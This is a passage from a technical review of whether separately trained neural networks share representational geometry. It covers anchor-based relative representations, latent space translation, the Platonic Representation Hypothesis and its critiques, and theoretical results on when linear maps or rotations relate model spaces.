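s(x, a) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

where x and a now stand for the vectors themselves, μ is the average of all the model's vectors and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how far they spread in each direction. If the space is stretched, rotated and shifted, so that x becomes Mx + c, then Σ becomes MΣMᵀ and the M's cancel. The similarity stays the same. (In practice Svendsen and colleagues adjust Σ slightly to keep the calculation stable, so the cancellation is only approximate.)

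With both changes, top-1 accuracy rose to between 82% and 96%. Template sentences are an easy test, but the original method did much worse on the same sentences, which strongly suggests that the models did share structure and that cosine similarity had obscured it. However, the revised method needs much more paired data. On CIFAR-100, accuracy levelled off only with 5,000 to 10,000 known pairs for building the anchors, compared with a few hundred in the original experiments. The new similarity was also not enough by itself, since with random anchors it often gave lower accuracy than cosine.

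Another variant, in *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (2025), replaces the angle between an input and each anchor with the distance between them along the curved surface on which the data lie. Stitching large vision models was often more accurate with this distance than with cosine similarity.

### Using the anchors to fit a map

A decoder must be trained to use relative representations, so an existing classifier, probe or reward model trained on ordinary vectors can't take them as input. *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* (Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses the anchors to estimate a map from one space to the other.

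This is the direct matching described earlier, extended to networks of different design and to different kinds of data. The rows of X and Y are now the anchors' vectors, with each coordinate rescaled and zeros added to the shorter vectors. The best orthogonal map has the exact solution R = UVᵀ, where U and V come from the singular value decomposition XᵀY = USVᵀ, in which U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal. Maiorca and colleagues compared this map with an unrestricted linear map and with an affine one, which also allows a shift.

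Averaged over pairs of image encoders on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, classifiers scored 0.76 with their own encoder's vectors and 0.71 with another encoder's vectors after an orthogonal map. Relative representations gave 0.30. An unrestricted linear map gave only 0.62, even though every orthogonal map is also a linear map. The linear map probably overfit the anchors, because there were only about as many anchors as dimensions. Restricting the map to rotations and reflections helps because the vectors from these encoders differ by roughly a rotation or reflection.

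An orthogonal map is not the best fit for every pair of networks. For autoencoders that differed only in their random initialization, an affine map gave vectors closer to the correct ones. Maiorca and colleagues conclude that a wider class of transformations relates such spaces.

They also joined text encoders to image classifiers, using news articles and their accompanying pictures as pairs. Some image classifiers did better on the translated text than on the pictures they had learned from. An article's topic is probably clearer from its text than from its picture, so this result is better evidence of the text encoders' quality than of a close match between the two spaces.

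Maiorca and colleagues fitted their maps to pairs of vectors, never to class labels, so the objection that fitting to labels can stitch unrelated networks together doesn't apply. For anyone with pairs who wants to move a linear probe from one model to another, a fitted map looks like the better choice.

### What the anchors already settle

Each anchor is a known pair, and the experimenter supplies these pairs at the start by listing the anchors in the same order for both networks. Suppose a second network has exactly the geometry of the toy example, but its anchors are listed in the order 2, 3, 1. The input's description becomes (0.8, 0, 0.6). Its cosine similarity with the correct description, (0.6, 0.8, 0), is only 0.48, even though the two spaces are identical. Three anchors have 6 possible orders, and 300 anchors have 300!, a number with more than 600 digits.

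The phrase "zero-shot" can be misleading, because the method still relies on paired data even though the decoder gets no further training. In the language experiments, the pairs came from a translation system or from aligned Wikipedia sentences, so they depended on people's knowledge of what the sentences meant.

Moschella's doctoral thesis, *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), describes the method as using a partial correspondence between two datasets. It lists two limitations: the engineer may not know what kind of transformation relates the spaces, and may have few pairs of corresponding examples. Later work by the same research group addressed the first limitation by combining several relative representations, each insensitive to a different kind of transformation.

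Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, covers fourteen projects, including applications to reinforcement learning, steering vectors and brain scans of people exposed to the same stimuli. He treats correspondence as the basic ingredient in all of them because it "breaks the symmetry of arbitrary implementation choices", such as the direction of a network's axes. On this account, the shared geometry is real but becomes visible only once somebody has specified which items match. This strongly supports the claim that similarities can replace coordinates when matching pairs are known, but it leaves open whether a procedure could find the reference points by itself.

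### Growing a set of anchors from fifteen pairs

An experiment by Cannistraci, Moschella and colleagues (2023) comes closest to an answer in this line of work. In *Bootstrapping Parallel Anchors for Relative Representations*, they took the same 20,000 words in FastText and Word2Vec, shuffled them, and kept only 15 known pairs. They chose another 285 anchor words in one space and had to find their counterparts in the other.

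The procedure starts with random vectors as guesses for the missing counterparts. It computes the relative representation of every word in both spaces, using the 15 known anchors and the 285 guesses. The Sinkhorn algorithm then estimates which words correspond, and the procedure adjusts the guesses to make the relative representations of matched words more similar. After 250 rounds, it replaces each guess with the nearest actual word.

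| Anchors | Words, mean reciprocal rank | Words, average cosine | Images, mean reciprocal rank | Images, average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 known pairs | 0.11–0.15 | 0.85 | 0.03–0.04 | 0.96–0.97 |
| 15 known pairs and 285 found | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.23–0.28 | 0.97 |
| 300 known pairs | 0.94–0.98 | 0.86 | 0.27–0.28 | 0.97 |

The found anchors did slightly better than the true ones on words, presumably because the procedure chooses them to make the two spaces agree. On images, they almost matched the true ones, although neither set did well. Average cosine similarity was again a poor guide to retrieval, because for images it hardly changed between the first row, where retrieval almost completely failed, and the last.

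The word result is impressive because the word vectors have about 300 dimensions, and 15 pairs can fix a rotation in at most 15 of them. The geometry of the two spaces must have determined most of the rest of the rotation. But the conditions were favourable, since both spaces contained the same words and so every word had a counterpart. On a harder task, predicting star ratings across English and Spanish, the anchors the method found recovered only about half of the accuracy lost by having 15 pairs instead of 300.

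Cannistraci and colleagues left the removal of the 15 pairs to future research. A later method, mini-vec2vec, replaces known anchors with clusters that it matches between the two spaces.

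## Do networks become more alike as they improve?

Fifteen known pairs were enough to match two sets of word vectors because the two spaces already had nearly the same shape. If networks become more alike as they improve, future models should need even fewer pairs, and perhaps none. Huh and colleagues predict this convergence in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis". Later measurements support part of the prediction, and the evidence is much stronger for models that handle the same kind of data than for a vision model and a language model.

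### The hypothesis

According to Huh and colleagues, networks with different objectives, training data and modalities (such as images or text) "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". By this they mean a representation of how likely events in the world are, including which events tend to occur together. For example, a photograph of a dog on a beach and the caption "a dog on a beach" record the same event in different ways. Under this hypothesis, a vision model trained only on photographs and a language model trained only on text both gradually recover the events behind their data. The hypothesis is named after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects.

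In the Anna Karenina scenario from the stitching experiments, successful networks resemble each other, but this could be because they share a bias. The Platonic hypothesis adds that what they share reflects the world.

Huh and colleagues accept that two models can converge only on what their data have in common. A caption can't convey everything about watching a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to draw "I believe in the freedom of speech". They also accept that specialised systems, such as one that only predicts protein structures, may use shortcuts that no general model would, and that researchers tend to build systems that imitate people, which could by itself produce some of the convergence.

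### The original measurements

Their first test compared 78 vision models with each other, using 1,000 photographs of places. Models that could solve more of a set of 19 image tasks also represented the photographs more similarly. The weaker models differed from each other as well as from the strong ones.

The better-known test compares vision models with language models. Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. For each image, they found the ten other images nearest to it in the vision model's space and the ten other captions nearest to its caption in the language model's space, then counted how many of those captions belonged to those images. Since nobody knows in advance which layers should correspond, they compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and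 kept the highest score.

Language models that were better at predicting ordinary web text agreed more with vision models, and the relationship was roughly a straight line. Better vision models also agreed more with language models. CLIP, a vision model that learns from images together with their captions, had the highest scores. Its scores dropped after further training on image classification alone.

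Language models whose representations were more similar to those of DINOv2, a vision model trained on images without captions or labels, also scored higher on tests of common sense (HellaSwag) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

But even the best-matched models in the main comparison scored only 0.16 out of 1, meaning they shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap reflects noise or major differences.

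### Neighbours and distances

The score in this test is mutual kNN, short for mutual k-nearest neighbours. Write N_A(i) for the k nearest neighbours of input i in model A, and N_B(i) for its k nearest in model B. With n inputs,

mutual kNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

where the bars count the items that appear in both sets. The order of the neighbours and their distances make no difference.

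In CKA, the score used in the stitching studies, every pair of inputs contributes, including pairs that have nothing to do with each other.

The two scores can disagree completely. In this example, three models each place five inputs on a line.

| Model | Kitten | Cat | Dog | Truck | Bus | Mutual kNN with A, k = 1 | Mutual kNN with A, k = 2 | CKA with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
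| B | 0 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.93 |
| C | 1 | 0 | −20 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.16 |

Model B swaps the cat and the dog. This changes the nearest neighbours of all three animals, while the truck and the bus keep theirs, so mutual kNN with k = 1 is 2/5. For CKA, subtract the average position, 5, from each model's positions. A becomes (−5, −4, −2, 5, 6) and B becomes (−5, −2, −4, 5, 6). The dot product of A with B is 102, and that of each with itself is 106. In one dimension, CKA is the square of the ratio of these two numbers, (102/106)² = 0.93. The swap lowers CKA only slightly because the animals are still far from the vehicles.

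In model C, every input has the same nearest neighbour as in A. But the dog is far from everything else, the kitten and cat are close to the vehicles, and CKA drops to 0.16.

Huh and colleagues chose mutual kNN after finding only a very weak trend with CKA, even among models of the same modality. They thought CKA was too strict, since it may not matter exactly how similar two unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. The trend became clearer as they reduced the neighbourhood size k. Mutual kNN is a reasonable measure, but it supports a weaker claim, because aligning two spaces with a map that preserves all distances, such as a rotation, requires the distances between unrelated things to match too.

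### Agreement by chance

Even unrelated models get nonzero scores on both measures by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that this chance score depends on the models' width and depth, so scores can rise from small to large models even when the larger models are no more alike.

Width is the number of coordinates in each vector. Suppose two unrelated models each have d independent coordinates with variance 1. Apart from a factor that cancels, the numerator in the earlier formula for CKA adds up d × d squared covariances, one for each pair of coordinates across the two models. The true covariances are all zero, but each estimate from n inputs is slightly off, and its square averages 1/(n − 1). The sum is therefore about d²/n. The denominator is about d when n is much larger than d, so the chance score is roughly d/n. With 100 coordinates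 and 1,000 inputs, unrelated models score about 0.1. In the Wikipedia test, d/n ranged from 0.19 to 8, and the wider models tended to be the more capable ones.

Mutual kNN has a different chance score, k/(n − 1), because each of the other n − 1 inputs is equally likely to turn up among an input's k neighbours. For ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs it is about 0.01, whatever the width. (For the five-item example it is 0.25 with one neighbour and 0.5 with two, so tiny examples flatter the models.)

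Depth matters because Huh and colleagues kept the best score over all pairs of layers. Two models with 30 layers each have 900 pairs, while two with 10 layers each have 100, and the best of 900 chance scores tends to be higher than the best of 100. Gröger and colleagues simulated models whose layers contained only random numbers, and the best CKA score was clearly higher with 128 layers than with 2.

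Their remedy is a permutation test. They compute the score with the true pairs, then shuffle the inputs of one model so that each image is matched with a random caption, and compute the score again. Many shuffles give the range of scores that arise by chance. They take as a threshold, τ, the value that chance scores exceed only 5% of the time, and rescale the observed score s:

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

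A perfect score stays at 1. When the reported score is the best over many layer pairs, they apply each shuffle to all the layers at once and again take the best score, so that the threshold accounts for choosing the best of many pairs.

Suppose a small model scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.20, and a large model scores 0.70 with a threshold of 0.60. Their calibrated scores are 0.50 and 0.25. The large model looked more similar before calibration, but chance could account for most of its score.

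Gröger and colleagues applied the test to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the same 1,024 Wikipedia items. The correlation between CKA scores and the language model's ability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. For Procrustes distance, which measures the mismatch left after the best orthogonal map, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For mutual kNN, it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no agreement after calibration, so the models seem to agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how near they are.

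They therefore propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an Aristotelian one, named after Plato's student, which says that capable models converge on shared local neighbourhoods. This claim is weaker because models with the same overall geometry must have the same neighbours, but model C shows that the reverse is not true. They found the same pattern when they compared language models with sufficiently large models trained on video.

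The permutation test compares the true pairing only with random ones, so it can't rule out misleading mappings like those Roads and Love found.

### Ten neighbours among fifteen million

Mutual kNN becomes stricter as the collection of items grows, because the ten nearest items get closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a car. In a small collection, a vision model and a language model may both pick another car as the nearest item because nothing else is closer. In a large one, they may reasonably pick different items, because the vision model can find a car in the same pose and the language model can find a caption about the same make of car.

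To see how much this matters, they kept the original 1,024 items as queries and searched for their neighbours in larger and larger collections, up to 15 million captioned images from the web. The models were DINOv2 and a three-billion-parameter version of OpenLLaMA.

| Neighbours compared | Score with 1,024 items | Score with 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest only (k = 1) | 0.058 | 0.001 |
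| Ten nearest (k = 10) | 0.135 | 0.008 |

Even 0.008 is far above chance, which is less than one in a million for ten neighbours among 15 million. But it means the two models share fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. When Koepke and colleagues looked at the remaining matches, they found that most were near-duplicates they had failed to filter out, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently.

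A stricter test lowers scores for all pairs of models, so the drop for vision and language would prove little without a comparison to pairs of the same modality. As the collection grew to a million items, two sizes of OpenLLaMA consistently shared between 0.59 and 0.62 of their nearest neighbours, and two sizes of DINOv2 shared between 0.35 and 0.45. Scores for same-modality pairs fell by at most a factor of two, while scores for vision-language pairs fell by a factor of about fifty. Two models can therefore agree on very fine neighbourhoods, but a vision model and a language model apparently don't.

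Koepke and colleagues also ruled out several other explanations. The drop remained when they reselected the best layers for each collection, used larger models or models from other families, and replaced Wikipedia's captions with detailed descriptions of about 500 words. The longer descriptions raised the scores, but the scores still fell.

When the neighbourhood grew with the collection, always covering the nearest 1% of items (k = n/100), agreement was about the same at every collection size. This suggests that the models agree on broad categories, placing cars near cars and birds near birds, but differ on which cars are most alike.

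This changes the meaning of Gröger and colleagues' result, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1% of the collection. In a collection of a million, the same share would be 10,000 neighbours, too many to count as local. Koepke and colleagues therefore argue that the "local" agreement that survives calibration is itself coarse, and that the local and global scores measured the same broad overlap. Model B shows this on a small scale. It agrees with A fairly well on the nearest two items, which are mostly "the other animals", but badly on the nearest one.

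The rising trend also depends on how coarsely agreement is measured. In a set of a million items, better language models no longer agreed more with DINOv2 about each item's ten nearest neighbours, but they did when the comparison used the nearest 1%.

A further experiment by Koepke and colleagues exposed a weakness in mutual kNN. The Wikipedia test gives each image one caption, but real images can have many captions, and real captions can fit many images. When the researchers added extra captions for each image, or extra images for each caption, mutual kNN fell, even when they counted any caption of the right image as a match. If an image has eleven captions, they crowd its neighbourhood in the text space but not in the image space. Some low scores on realistic data may therefore reflect uneven crowding more than the models themselves.

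### Same links, different lengths

Gröger and colleagues compared neighbours at short range with distances at long range. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this changes both the range and the thing being compared. Perhaps, at every range, models agree on which items are related but disagree about distances.

To separate the two, You and colleagues needed a long-range measure that ignores distances, so they used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. In model A, the tree links kitten to cat, cat to dog, dog to truck and truck to bus. Model C's tree has three of these four links but joins the vehicles to the kitten instead of the dog, so the overlap is 3/4.

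On the same 204 pairs of vision and language models, tree overlap persisted after calibration and generally rose with model size, as mutual kNN did. The two measures ranked the pairs almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

You and colleagues then weighted each shared link by how closely the models agree about its length. A 10% difference in length leaves about 91% of a link's weight at the most tolerant setting, about 39% at the next, and almost nothing at the third. Across these settings, agreement between neighbours fell to 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value, and tree overlap fell by nearly the same proportions. You and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter rule inevitably lowers scores, but the advantage of larger models also shrank as the rule became stricter, which is more informative. They conclude that models converge on structure (which items are related) and much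 less on geometry (how far apart they are).

It is doubtful that the tree measures long-range structure. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, prove that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and that these links make up at least half the tree. In the example, all three links that A and C share are nearest-neighbour links, and A's only long-range link, from dog to truck, is not shared. For the real vision and language models, nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the shared links. There were more of the remaining shared links than chance would produce, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that their number increases with model size. You and colleagues' case for growing long-range agreement is therefore weak, but their finding about distances does not depend on the tree, since mutual kNN gave the same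 result.

### Ordering the rival hypotheses

Shi and colleagues argue that much of this dispute comes from studies applying tests of different strength. One test is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first must also pass the second. Their main examples, from strongest to weakest, are:

- agreement on all distances exactly
- agreement on all distances up to a change of scale, which guarantees a perfect CKA score
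- agreement on the order of all distances, from the shortest to the longest
- agreement on the order of distances from each item separately
- agreement on each item's k nearest neighbours

Two models that agree on the order of all distances also agree on the spanning tree, but agreement on the spanning tree and agreement on neighbours do not imply each other. The idealised Platonic hypothesis is a claim about the kind of agreement at the top of this list, but the evidence for it is of the kind at the bottom. Two models could agree perfectly on the order of all distances and still get a low CKA score if one stretches long distances more than short ones.

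Shi and colleagues also question the calibration. The chance score for CKA depends on how many directions a layer's vectors effectively spread over, which varies by layer. When the reported score is the best over all layer pairs, the threshold comes from the pair that agrees most by chance, which may not be the pair with the most real agreement. If larger models have a few layers with very high chance scores, calibration can reverse a real trend, as in the example above, where 0.60 and 0.70 became 0.50 and 0.25. In the first generation of LLaMA models, calibration turned a positive trend in CKA with model size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the trend kept its direction after calibration. Mutual kNN avoids the problem because its chance score is the same for every layer.

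This seems a good objection to the claim that global convergence is an illusion, but it doesn't show that the convergence is real. The raw trend that Huh and colleagues found with CKA was weak, and Shi and colleagues themselves call the question open.

Their reply to Koepke and colleagues is less damaging. They show mathematically that enlarging the collection while keeping k fixed compares models over shorter distances, and they attribute at least part of the collapse to this change of scale. But Koepke and colleagues make much the same point and base their argument that agreement is coarse on it. A change of scale also can't explain why agreement did not collapse for same-modality pairs under the same conditions. The two groups agree that the score is stable when the neighbourhood grows with the collection. They differ mainly over whether agreement at that scale should be called convergence.

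### Newer and better language models

The hypothesis can be tested on language models released since the original study. If agreement rises with ability, these models should agree with vision models more than the older ones did.

Koepke and colleagues repeated the original test with 55 language models. They measured ability with four benchmarks: ARC (science questions), MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K and LogiQA2 (logic). Some models beat the strongest of the original set on at least one benchmark. For these models, the old trend line predicted agreement with DINOv2 less accurately than guessing their average did. Agreement seemed to have levelled off. The trend partly continued when ability was measured by HellaSwag and the prediction of Wikipedia text, which are closer to what language models learn in training.

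The captions may explain some of this. Wikipedia captions are short and often say little about what is visible, and Huh and colleagues already found that more detailed captions raise agreement. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compares 21 language models with DINOv3, the successor of DINOv2, on several collections of captioned images. The table gives the correlation between the language models' MMLU scores and their agreement with DINOv3.

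| Captions | Correlation with MMLU | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| CC3M (short, machine-written) | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Wikipedia | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| DOCCI (long, detailed, written by people) | 0.66 | 0.001 |
| DOCCI, shortened to a tenth of the length | 0.59 | 0.005 |

The shortened captions came from a language model prompted to keep the most important content. Since the correlation hardly changed, length alone can't explain the difference between the collections, and Herbst and colleagues attribute it to captions that are clean and describe what the image shows. Calibration did not change the result. The correlation on DOCCI was higher, at 0.73, when ARC replaced MMLU, but there was no significant correlation with GSM8K. Herbst and colleagues suggest that vision and language models share factual knowledge, which mathematical problems hardly draw on.

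So Wikipedia captions at least partly explain the levelling-off that Koepke and colleagues found. This is still in doubt because, with about twenty models, correlations of 0.46 and 0.66 are not very far apart, and the collections differ in their images as well as their captions. Herbst and colleagues also used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, the coarse setting in which Koepke and colleagues find a trend too. Nobody has yet shown that better language models agree more with vision models on fine distinctions, whatever the quality of the captions.

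### Within one modality and across two

There is strong evidence that models of the same modality agree closely. Koepke and colleagues measured this agreement on ImageNet photographs with a rank correlation between two models' lists of pairwise distances, which is 1 when both models put the distances in the same order. Vision models from the same family scored about 0.95, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 about 0.82. Six language models from different developers, given detailed descriptions of the photographs, also agreed on fine detail, scoring between 0.94 and 0.98 on the order of distances within a single category, such as one breed of dog.

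Whether this agreement grows as models improve is less certain. The main evidence is Huh and colleagues' comparison of 78 vision models, but 61 were fairly small convolutional networks, and many were trained on synthetic images. The weak models may have differed from each other because their training data differed. Later disputes over calibration and collection size mostly concern agreement between vision and language models, so the rise in agreement within a single modality has had less scrutiny.

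All the studies find that models of different modalities agree well above chance, but well below the level of models of the same modality. On the more informative captions, Herbst and colleagues found that separately trained vision and language models shared just over 30% of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 50% for two models of the same modality. That 30% is more than the image and text halves of CLIP share with each other, even though CLIP is trained to bring matching images and captions together. The agreement is concentrated in a small part of the representation. On the Wikipedia items, Herbst and colleagues could reduce the language models' vectors from thousands of dimensions to about a hundred with little loss of agreement.

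Koepke and colleagues found something similar on the ImageNet photographs. Agreement between vision and language was highest, at 0.75, when they kept only the three main directions of variation in each space. Including the other directions lowered it to 0.55. Models of the same modality agreed about those other directions, so they were not just noise. Longer descriptions helped only until they reached 100 to 250 words, and vision and language still disagreed about the finer order after that. Information missing from the captions therefore seems to explain part of the gap, and different ways of organising the same information seem to explain the rest.

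A goal that depends only on broad categories, such as preferring animals to vehicles, might survive translation between a vision model and a language model. But if the goal depends on the difference between two similar outcomes, the models must also agree on fine structure, and only models of the same modality have been shown to do that.

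## Why would separately trained networks agree, and up to what transformation?

An explanation of why networks agree should also predict what kind of map connects their spaces. The map could be a rotation or a general linear map, which can distort distances and angles, but some pairs of spaces are not connected by any linear map.

Huh and colleagues suggest three general pressures towards agreement. As the number of tasks grows, fewer representations are good enough for all of them. Larger networks are more likely to reach the best representation, and networks tend to learn simple solutions. These pressures would make agreement more likely, but they don't determine what kind of transformation relates one network's representation to another's. To determine that, researchers have had to assume particular training objectives.

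### Similarity as co-occurrence

Contrastive learning trains a network to distinguish pairs of observations that occur together from random pairs. Huh and colleagues argue that this makes the similarity of two observations equal to their pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often they occur together than chance would predict:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

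Suppose 10% of the observations in a stream are of a dog and 5% are of a beach. If the two were unrelated, 0.5% of pairs of observations close together in time would be a dog followed by a beach. If the actual figure is 2%, the ratio of actual to expected is 4, and the PMI, which is the base-2 logarithm of that ratio, is 2. If a spreadsheet also makes up 5% of observations but follows a dog in 0.125% of pairs, the ratio is ¼ and the PMI is −2.

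If we mix these true pairs with an equal number of random ones, the odds that a pairing of a dog with a beach is true are 4 to 1, because that pairing is four times as common among the true pairs. A learner that scores each pair by the dot product of its two vectors does best when the score is the logarithm of these odds, which is the PMI. A different mix adds the same constant to every score, so in general the learner's Gram matrix is the PMI table plus a constant.

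Huh and colleagues then imagine a world of discrete events in which every event has exactly one image and one caption, and no two events share either. Images of dogs and beaches occur together exactly as often as their captions do. A vision learner and a language learner therefore fit the same PMI table, and their Gram matrices are equal after centring. Two sets of vectors with the same Gram matrix differ only by an orthogonal map, so in this world a rotation or reflection would translate between vision and language.

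As a partial check, Huh and colleagues measured how often colours occur within four pixels of each other in CIFAR-10 images, then arranged the colours so that those often found near each other were close together. The layout roughly matched both human colour perception and the distances between 20 colour words in language models. Colours are a favourable case because their names and geometry are simple.

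The argument needs strong assumptions. Real captions leave things out, so the one-to-one match fails. It's also possible that no set of vectors fits the PMI table. For example, left gloves may turn up with right gloves more often than with other left gloves, and right gloves likewise. The squared distance between the two vectors would have to be

PMI(left, left) + PMI(right, right) − 2 PMI(left, right)

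which is negative if the last PMI is larger than the other two. Adding a constant to the table doesn't help, because it cancels. Huh and colleagues prove that suitable vectors exist if events recur near themselves often enough and the PMIs of different events are similar, a condition they admit is somewhat strict.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, raise further objections. The PMI table may differ between datasets and between modalities. The table covers billions of items, while representations have at most a few thousand coordinates, so even an approximate fit requires the table to have a simple structure that nobody has demonstrated. CLIP also adjusts the scale of its scores during training, which changes the best solution. Many models, including ordinary language models, don't learn contrastively. These objections suggest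 that the PMI argument shows that two modalities could lead to the same geometry, but doesn't explain why existing models agree.

### Identical predictions and linear maps

A different argument covers language models. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider models that compute a vector f(x) for the input and a vector g(y) for each possible output, such as a class label or the next word, and predict

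p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. GPT-2, GPT-3, BERT and many image classifiers have this form.

Suppose two such models make identical predictions. In the ratio of two outputs' probabilities the denominators cancel, and taking the logarithm gives

f(x)·(g(y₁) − g(y₂)) = log [ p(y₁ | x) / p(y₂ | x) ]

The right-hand side is the same for both models. If the vectors have M coordinates, choose M pairs of outputs and put the differences g(y₁) − g(y₂) into the columns of a matrix, L for the first model and L′ for the second. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x) for every input, and if both matrices are invertible,

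f′(x) = A f(x), with A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ

The matrix A is the same for all inputs, so one linear map connects the two spaces.

The matrices can be invertible only if there are at least M + 1 outputs, where M is the number of coordinates in the representation, and the outputs' vectors vary in every direction. GPT-2 has about 50,000 possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than its representation has coordinates. A classifier with ten classes can meet the condition only if its representation has nine coordinates or fewer.

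The theorem applies only to the last layer before the output. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the models' last layers were closer to being linear transformations of each other than three earlier layers were. This fits the theorem, although the four models did not make identical predictions.

### Why a linear map preserves less

An invertible linear map can change which inputs look similar without changing any prediction. Suppose the earlier toy model of a cat, a kitten and a truck has an output "purrs" with the vector (1, 0). A second model sends each input (x, y) to (x − 2y, −x + 3y) and uses (3, 2) as its vector for "purrs".

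| Input | First model | Second model | Dot product with "purrs" in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (3, 1) | (1, 0) | 3 |
| Kitten | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | 2 |
| Truck | (−1, 3) | (−7, 10) | −1 |

If the second model adjusts all its other output vectors in the same way, the two models make identical predictions. But the cosine similarity of kitten and cat falls from 0.99 to 0, while that of kitten and truck rises from 0.14 to 0.82, so truck is now kitten's nearest neighbour.

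A linear map preserves straight lines, midpoints and analogies (if a − b = c − d in one space, the same holds in the other). Every linear probe also has an exact counterpart in the other space, given by the earlier formula for scoring vectors. But matching models by comparing their similarity structures could fail on these two models, even though an exact translation between them exists.

### Nearly identical predictions

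Real models never make exactly the same predictions. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that models with nearly the same predictions can have very different representations. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average difference between two models' log-probabilities for each output, weighted by the probability one of the models assigns to that output.

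Their construction starts with a classifier in which the images of each class form a cluster near their class's output vector. They rearrange the clusters together with their output vectors. Every image is still closest to the right output vector, so the top predictions stay the same and only the small probabilities of the other classes change. Making the output vectors longer shrinks these small probabilities towards zero. As the length grew from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between the original and the rearranged model fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between the two models' representations, which is 1 when a linear map relates two spaces perfectly, stayed at about 0.001.

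Two classifiers can give nearly the same outputs and still represent an input differently, because the equations in Roeder and colleagues' proof use the logarithms of all the probabilities, including tiny ones. Suppose both classifiers are almost certain that a photograph shows a cat, but one gives "truck" a probability of one in ten thousand and the other one in a hundred million. This adds only about 0.001 to the KL divergence, but the natural logarithms differ by 9.2, which directly affects where the photograph lies in each model's representation space.

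Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in two ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional representations. The truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships in one network, and between automobiles and horses in the other. The canonical correlation was 0.55, although the test losses were almost equal (1.19 and 1.18). The KL divergence between the two was about 1.1, so their predictions were not close, and the example shows only that equally good networks can differ, which is a weaker claim than the theorem. Two dimensions also force ten clusters into a ring, and networks with hundreds of dimensions may be less prone to such rearrangements.

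They also define a stricter distance between predictions, based on how much the differences in log-probability vary, and prove that a small distance limits how different the representations can be. If the distance is ε and the vectors have M coordinates, the dissimilarity is at most 2Mε, on a scale where values near 1 mean almost no similarity. The limit is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two coordinates but about 0.00065 for 768. The CIFAR-10 models were not close enough for the limit to apply. On a small artificial task, wider networks were closer by this measure and had more similar representations.

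### Conditions for a rotation

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, show when the map is a rotation. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns to give similar vectors to the two inputs in a positive pair, such as two photographs of one scene. A second part of the objective stops it from giving every input the same vector. They prove the full result for a version in which this part whitens the vectors, meaning that each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated.

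Suppose every state of the world has its own image and its own caption, and the positive pairs used to train an image model and a text model join the same states equally often. The two training problems are then identical except for the names of the inputs, so they have the same solutions. If the solution is unique up to rotation, a rotation relates the two models' vectors.

A whitened JEPA with k coordinates keeps the k features of the world that stay most constant within positive pairs. The theorem requires a gap in constancy between the last feature kept and the first one left out, because otherwise the choice of features isn't unique. Suppose two models each have one coordinate, and whether a scene is indoors is exactly as constant as whether it contains an animal. One model might keep the first feature and the other the second, and no rotation would relate them. When two models' positive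 pairs differ, the possible mismatch between the models grows with that difference and shrinks as the gap widens.

In practice, every observation also has details of its own, such as the wording of a caption or the lighting of a photograph. Two separate photographs of a scene share only the scene, but two crops of one photograph also share its lighting, so a model trained on crops may use some of its coordinates for lighting, which no caption determines. Balestriero and LeCun call next-token prediction a poor choice of pairs, because the beginning of a document and its continuation share the author's style as well as a subject. In their analysis, as in Roeder and colleagues', next-token prediction determines a representation at best up to an invertible linear map.

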